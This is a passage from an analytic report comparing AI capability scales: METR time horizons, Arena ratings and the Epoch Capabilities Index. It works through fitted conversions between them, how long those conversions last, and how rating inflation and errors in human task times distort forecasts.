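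METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated" about a month after the suite's release. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans more than three and a half doublings.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results on new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. The upper part of the scale, which matters most for the newest models, therefore relies more on estimates than the part below it, where METR has timed most tasks.

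Expert estimates keep the old and new tasks in the same unit, since an expert who estimates 40 hours is trying to predict how long a baseliner would need. But they weaken the connection between the two suites. Similar people were timed on the short tasks in both, whereas the connection for the longest tasks depends on experts judging a week's work as accurately as a day's.

Running the same models on old and new tasks could test whether the two sets of task times are on the same scale. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 10 hours on the old tasks and 14 hours on the new ones. Either the new human times are 40% too long, or the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests. Timing people on some of the new tasks would be the only way to tell which. A conversion would need only the size of the gap, since dividing the new times by 1.4 would put both sets of tasks on the same scale.

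Only models with time horizons near the boundary between the old and new suites are suitable for this test, and models are improving so fast that only a few releases fall in that range. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour time horizon would complete only 8% of 32-hour tasks, so its results on the new tasks would contain little information. The strongest models complete nearly all the old tasks, so a few odd failures determine their time horizons there.

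Some of the new work is also hard to put on the scale. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon requires each attempt to be judged a success or a failure, so for work like this the horizon depends on who judges as well as on who is timed.

### When each anchor wears out

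| Scale | What stays fixed | What wears it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JP-TL-Bench | 70 passages, the anchors' saved translations, the judge and the code | New models beat nearly every anchor, or Google withdraws the judge |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The scores of two models | Few benchmarks can test both the anchors and the newest models |
| METR's time horizons | The working speed of one kind of person | Tasks become too long to time people on |

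Of the three, JP-TL-Bench holds the most fixed and, within its range, is the best protected against drift. It is also the narrowest, because it covers one skill and can't measure models far beyond its anchors. The index can, but a refit may change any score except the two assigned ones. METR's scale is the only one whose units mean something outside AI, but it is also the most expensive to maintain.

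Timing people on tasks becomes more expensive as models improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they rise tenfold in a year, so a frontier time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours, or more than a month and a half of full-time work. To time three people on each of 30 tasks of that length, METR would have to pay for about 24,000 hours of work, more than nine times the total used for the original time horizons.

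Keeping some models, tasks and baseliners in common between versions takes much less work. METR could run a dozen downloadable models, which no company can withdraw, on every new suite, choosing models with time horizons near the boundary between the old suite and the new one. It could also keep a set of private tasks unchanged between versions and have some of the same baseliners attempt both old and new tasks. SSDF's link to human chess ratings lapsed once programs became too strong. METR can still time people on tasks that take a few days, but each doubling of the time horizon makes that harder.

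## How long a fitted conversion lasts, with worked numbers

By Hilton's argument, each doubling of the time horizon should add 120 rating points. Arena and METR have scored enough of the same models to test that number. Ratings from a year earlier show how quickly a conversion goes out of date.

### Eight models with both scores

Arena (2026) ranks 427 text models in its list of 22 November 2026, and METR (2026) gives time horizons for some of them on suite 1.1. The fit below is this report's own calculation from these two sources, and neither Arena nor METR has published it.

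Arena's overview shows ratings for the top 15 models and a few cheap ones, and only ranks for the rest. Muse Spark 1.2, in 15th place, has 1493 points, and Granite 4.1 8B, apparently 294th, has 1305. In October, GPT-5 had 1435 and o3 had 1432. The other ratings in the table are straight-line estimates from rank, using these four ratings as fixed points.

| Model | Rank | Rating | Measured horizon | Horizon from the fit | Miss in doublings |
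| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 307 | 1296 | 3.5 min | 2.9 min | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 284 | 1312 | 3.6 min | 4.6 min | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 236 | 1347 | 5 min | 13 min | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 207 | 1368 | 60 min | 23 min | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 153 | 1407 | 101 min | 73 min | +0.5 |
| o3 | 119 | 1432 | 121 min | 150 min | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 1435 | 214 min | 164 min | +0.4 |
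| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 1470 | 320 min | 454 min | −0.5 |

The two scores put the eight models in the same order. The best straight line is

$$\log_2 h = -52.9 + \frac{R}{23.8}$$

with $h$ in minutes. The large negative offset only reflects how far a rating of zero is from any real model. In practical terms, a model rated 1383 gets a time horizon of 37 minutes, and each further 24 points doubles it.

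So $c$ is about 24, a fifth of the predicted 120. The scatter around the line gives a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 34. Changing any one of the ratings by ten points would change $c$ by about one, so errors in the ratings estimated from rank can't explain the gap.

The fit didn't use Claude Opus 4.6, so we can test the conversion on it. With METR's corrected method, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. At 120 points per doubling, that should be worth 156 points. Opus 4.6 has 1496 points, about 26 more than Opus 4.5 if we estimate Opus 4.5's rating from its rank. Even without that estimate, the difference can't be more than 61 points, because Opus 4.5 ranks above GPT-5, which is 61 points below Opus 4.6. The fitted line is much closer, giving Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 16 hours when METR measured 12.

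Arena's voters reward tone, formatting and good answers to short questions, none of which requires a model to finish a long task. Short questions alone could account for much of the shortfall. If voters choose at random whenever both models succeed or both fail, a model with a two-hour time horizon leads one with a one-hour horizon by only 24 points on tasks that take a person 11 minutes. On the same tasks, a model with a 20-hour horizon would lead one with a 10-hour horizon by only 3 points, because both would nearly always succeed.

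Something like this may be happening at the top of the list. Opus 4.6 has 1503 points at its high setting. Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list more than eight months later, has 1502 at its maximum setting. The conversion would give them nearly the same time horizon. If the newer model followed the trend that Kinniment and colleagues reported, in which time horizons double every 3.6 months, its time horizon should be more than four times as long as Opus 4.6's.

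### The same models a year earlier

In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed four models that also had METR time horizons, and their scores were within two points of one another. A year later, the same four models' scores were spread over 23 points. The last two columns show the results of applying the fitted line to each list.

| Model | October 2025 | October 2026 | Horizon from 2025 rating | Horizon from 2026 rating |
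| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1439 | 1432 | 3.1 h | 2.5 h |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1438 | 1455 | 3.0 h | 4.9 h |
| GPT-5 | 1437 | 1435 | 2.9 h | 2.7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1437 | 1448 | 2.9 h | 4.0 h |

Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose by almost two thirds although the model was the same. Its rating rose by 17 points, which is unlikely to be chance, because the 6,174 votes it had in October 2025 should determine a rating to within about 4 points. Both Claude models gained on the two OpenAI models, so a more plausible reason is the new source of votes that Arena added in May 2026, which has harder prompts and more coding. No single correction to the zero point would bring all four models back to their old ratings.

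These four models cover too narrow a range to give a meaningful $c$ when a new line is fitted to them alone. On METR's first suite, their time horizons were 94 minutes for o3, 114 for Opus 4.1, 122 for Sonnet 4.5 and 138 for GPT-5. These differ by only about half a doubling, and METR's uncertainty for each is about a factor of two in either direction. The best-fitting $c$ is −5 with the 2025 ratings, which would mean that better-rated models have shorter time horizons, and 170 with the 2026 ratings.

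A conversion has to specify the leaderboard as well as the date, because the gap between two models also depends on the kind of question. On LMArena's leaderboard for building websites, in the same October 2025 overview, GPT-5 had 1476 points and Sonnet 4.5 had 1386, although the two were level in ordinary chat. At 24 points per doubling, that 90-point lead implies a time horizon nearly 14 times as long, but METR had measured a difference of only 13% between the two models' horizons.

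### What a high correlation shows

Across the eight models, log horizon has a correlation of 0.96 with Arena rating and 0.95 with release date, so release date predicts a model's time horizon about as well as its rating does.

Newer models do better on nearly everything, so any two measures of AI progress that rise over time will be highly correlated, even if they measure quite different skills. A more informative test is whether a model that is ahead of the trend on one measure is also ahead on the other. When we remove the part of each score that release date explains, the correlation falls to 0.52. With eight models, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in four.

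The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, and it set GPT-5's score at 150. Their time horizons on METR's first suite were 9, 29 and 138 minutes. The correlation between the index and the log horizon is 0.98, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5.7 index points. Three models released over 15 months would probably give a high correlation whatever the two scales measured.

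Such a correlation shows that the two scales roughly agree about which models are better, but not that either conversion will hold for the next model. On this line, Claude Fable 5.2's index score of 174 converts to a time horizon of about 46 hours, while its Arena rating of 1502 converts to 19 hours. Differences between METR's two suites may account for part of the gap, but most of it probably arises because the index has kept rising while the Arena ratings of Anthropic's models have barely moved.

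The index scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a range of 152.5 to 163.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 5.7 points per doubling, the top of that range implies a time horizon about 3.6 times as long as the bottom does.

### Where equal steps stop being equal

Both conversions assume that a doubling means the same thing at every length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data, which has 79 families of tasks and covers AI systems up to Claude Mythos in May 2026.

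Their starting point was METR's fit with a single shared slope. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$, the same for every model:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $t$ is the human time of the task, and $f$ can be nonlinear but never decreases as $t$ increases. $f$ is set equal to $\log_2 t$ for the shortest and longest tasks, so its average slope against $\log_2 t$ is 1. If difficulty were linear in $\log_2 t$, $f$ would equal $\log_2 t$ for every task.

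METR had tried flexible curves before, and they predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each model. A shared curve combines the evidence from all the models about how hard tasks of each length are.

Their second fit also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than its length suggests. Tasks in the same family share part of that difference. The fit accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, so eight failures at the same task don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

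To compare the fits, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, varying the measure of accuracy and the weight given to large families. Both new fits beat the straight line on all 12. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new time horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The fits nearly coincide for the strongest models. The evidence for any one model is weak, and most of the individual comparisons could be due to chance, so the support for the new fits comes from the results for all the models together.

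Because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a model with a 15-minute time horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, and their success rates are close on tasks of every length.

To see the effect on $c$, suppose that ratings measure the same ability as METR's tasks. An increase of 1 in $\alpha$ multiplies the odds by $e$, which is worth $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ Elo points. At the time horizon the log-odds are zero, so $\alpha = \beta f(\log_2 h)$, and the number of points per doubling at any given time horizon is

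$$c(h) = 174\,\beta f'(\log_2 h)$$

The slope $f'$ is close to zero in the flat stretch, so $c$ is too. Suppose $\beta = 0.6$ and the tasks span 15 doublings, from a few seconds to 30 hours. If $f$ rises at a tenth of its overall average rate between 2 and 30 minutes, it has to rise at about 1.3 times that average elsewhere. Then $c$ is about 10 points per doubling in the flat stretch and 137 outside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would be worth 35 points, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would be worth 455. Using the average $c$ of 104 would be badly wrong for both steps.

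The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the two largest misses in the Arena fit, even though GPT-4o's time horizon is inside it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is above it. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores closely match METR's published log horizons. Their explanation is that METR's straight line uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so a local kink has little influence on it. The published time horizons therefore behave like ability scores expressed in minutes. Ability on METR's tasks rose a great deal between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model's Arena rating is only about 21 points higher.

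A conversion could target either METR's published time horizons or the quantity they estimate, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A fixed $c$ could in principle convert ratings into the published horizons, because those are close to linear in ability. But in the flat stretch the published horizons aren't accurate estimates of that task length, so converting ratings into it needs a $c$ that changes along the scale.

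Nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight part of the curve should continue for new, longer tasks, and the curve could flatten or steepen again. If it does, even a conversion that fits every current model perfectly could fail for the next one.

### The price of a one-off shift

An error that multiplies every human time by $k$ shifts every time horizon by $\log_2 k$ doublings. Multiplying $\log_2 k$ by $c$ gives the equivalent shift in rating points, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the equivalent amount of AI progress. The table converts four disturbances from METR's data in both ways, using $c$ values of 120 and 24 points per doubling and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

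| Change to the human times | Doublings | Points at 120 | Points at 24 | Months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the arithmetic mean (25% longer) | 0.32 | 39 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Count failed attempts (28–47% longer) | 0.36–0.56 | 43–67 | 9–13 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Baseliners' speed wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 1.20 | 144 | 29 | 4.3 |
| Time maintainers instead of contractors (12 times faster) | 3.58 | 430 | 86 | 12.9 |

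The months column is the most useful one for forecasts. A 2.3-fold error in human times can change the estimate of how much work a model can do from two hours to five, but it moves a forecast date by only about four months.

Moss's reanalysis of METR's data includes a larger shift of this kind. Moss calculated the 80% time horizon first for tasks of average difficulty for their length, and then for tasks drawn at random, some much harder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first method gives 21 minutes and the second gives less than one minute. But in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, switching methods moves the forecast date for an 80% time horizon of one month by only 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed shape of the trend. The shape matters more for distant thresholds. For a 50% time horizon of 125 years, steady exponential growth gives July 2032 and accelerating growth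 gives December 2029.

Errors in ratings change the estimated time horizon more when $c$ is small. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1501 ± 6 points in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's list from March 2026, and 1496 in November. That five-point fall shortens the estimated time horizon by 3% at 120 points per doubling and by 13% at 24. Choosing a different category of votes can change the estimate much more. Arena (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1549 points on software questions and 1527 overall. At 24 points per doubling, using the software rating with a conversion fitted to overall ratings would make the time horizon about 90% too long.

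### The price of a continuing drift

A one-off shift that applies to a whole series biases only its levels, but a continuing drift also biases its growth rate. If the pool deflates by $d$ points a year and one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to $c$ points, converting ratings to time horizons understates growth by $d/c$ doublings a year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. At 24 points per doubling, the best models should gain 80 points a year on a stable scale. If the pool deflates by 20 points a year, they gain only 60, and the conversion would give a doubling time of 4.8 months. If $c$ were 120 points per doubling, the same drift would reduce a yearly gain of 400 points to 380, and the conversion would give 3.8 months.

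Human completion times can drift as well. If METR's baseliners became 10% slower each year, time horizons would appear to double an extra 0.14 times a year. At the current pace of AI progress, that would shorten the apparent doubling time by only about 4%.

LMSYS gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a rating of 1201 in 2023, and the model's rank in November 2026 corresponds to about 1296. The model has not changed, so the scale has moved by about 95 points at that level, through some combination of a new zero point, new scoring rules and different voters. This drift is inflation, whereas strong newcomers lower existing ratings in a centred pool.

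Combining ratings from different years builds this drift into $c$. Between that version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled 7.7 times. The two models are 200 points apart on the November 2026 list, or 26 points per doubling. Using GPT-4's 2023 rating instead widens the gap to 295 points, or 38 per doubling. Arena's history of its top five models also joins lists from different years, so part of the nearly 500-point rise in their average may be inflation.

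If an error of one doubling is acceptable, a conversion lasts roughly $c/d$ years at these rates of drift. GPT-4's rating rose by roughly 32 points a year, so with a $c$ of 24 the conversion would last nine months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating rose by 17 points in a year, which would give about 17 months. If Opus 4.6 keeps losing points at the rate it did between March and November, its rating will take more than three years to fall by 24 points. With a $c$ of 120, each conversion would last five times as long.
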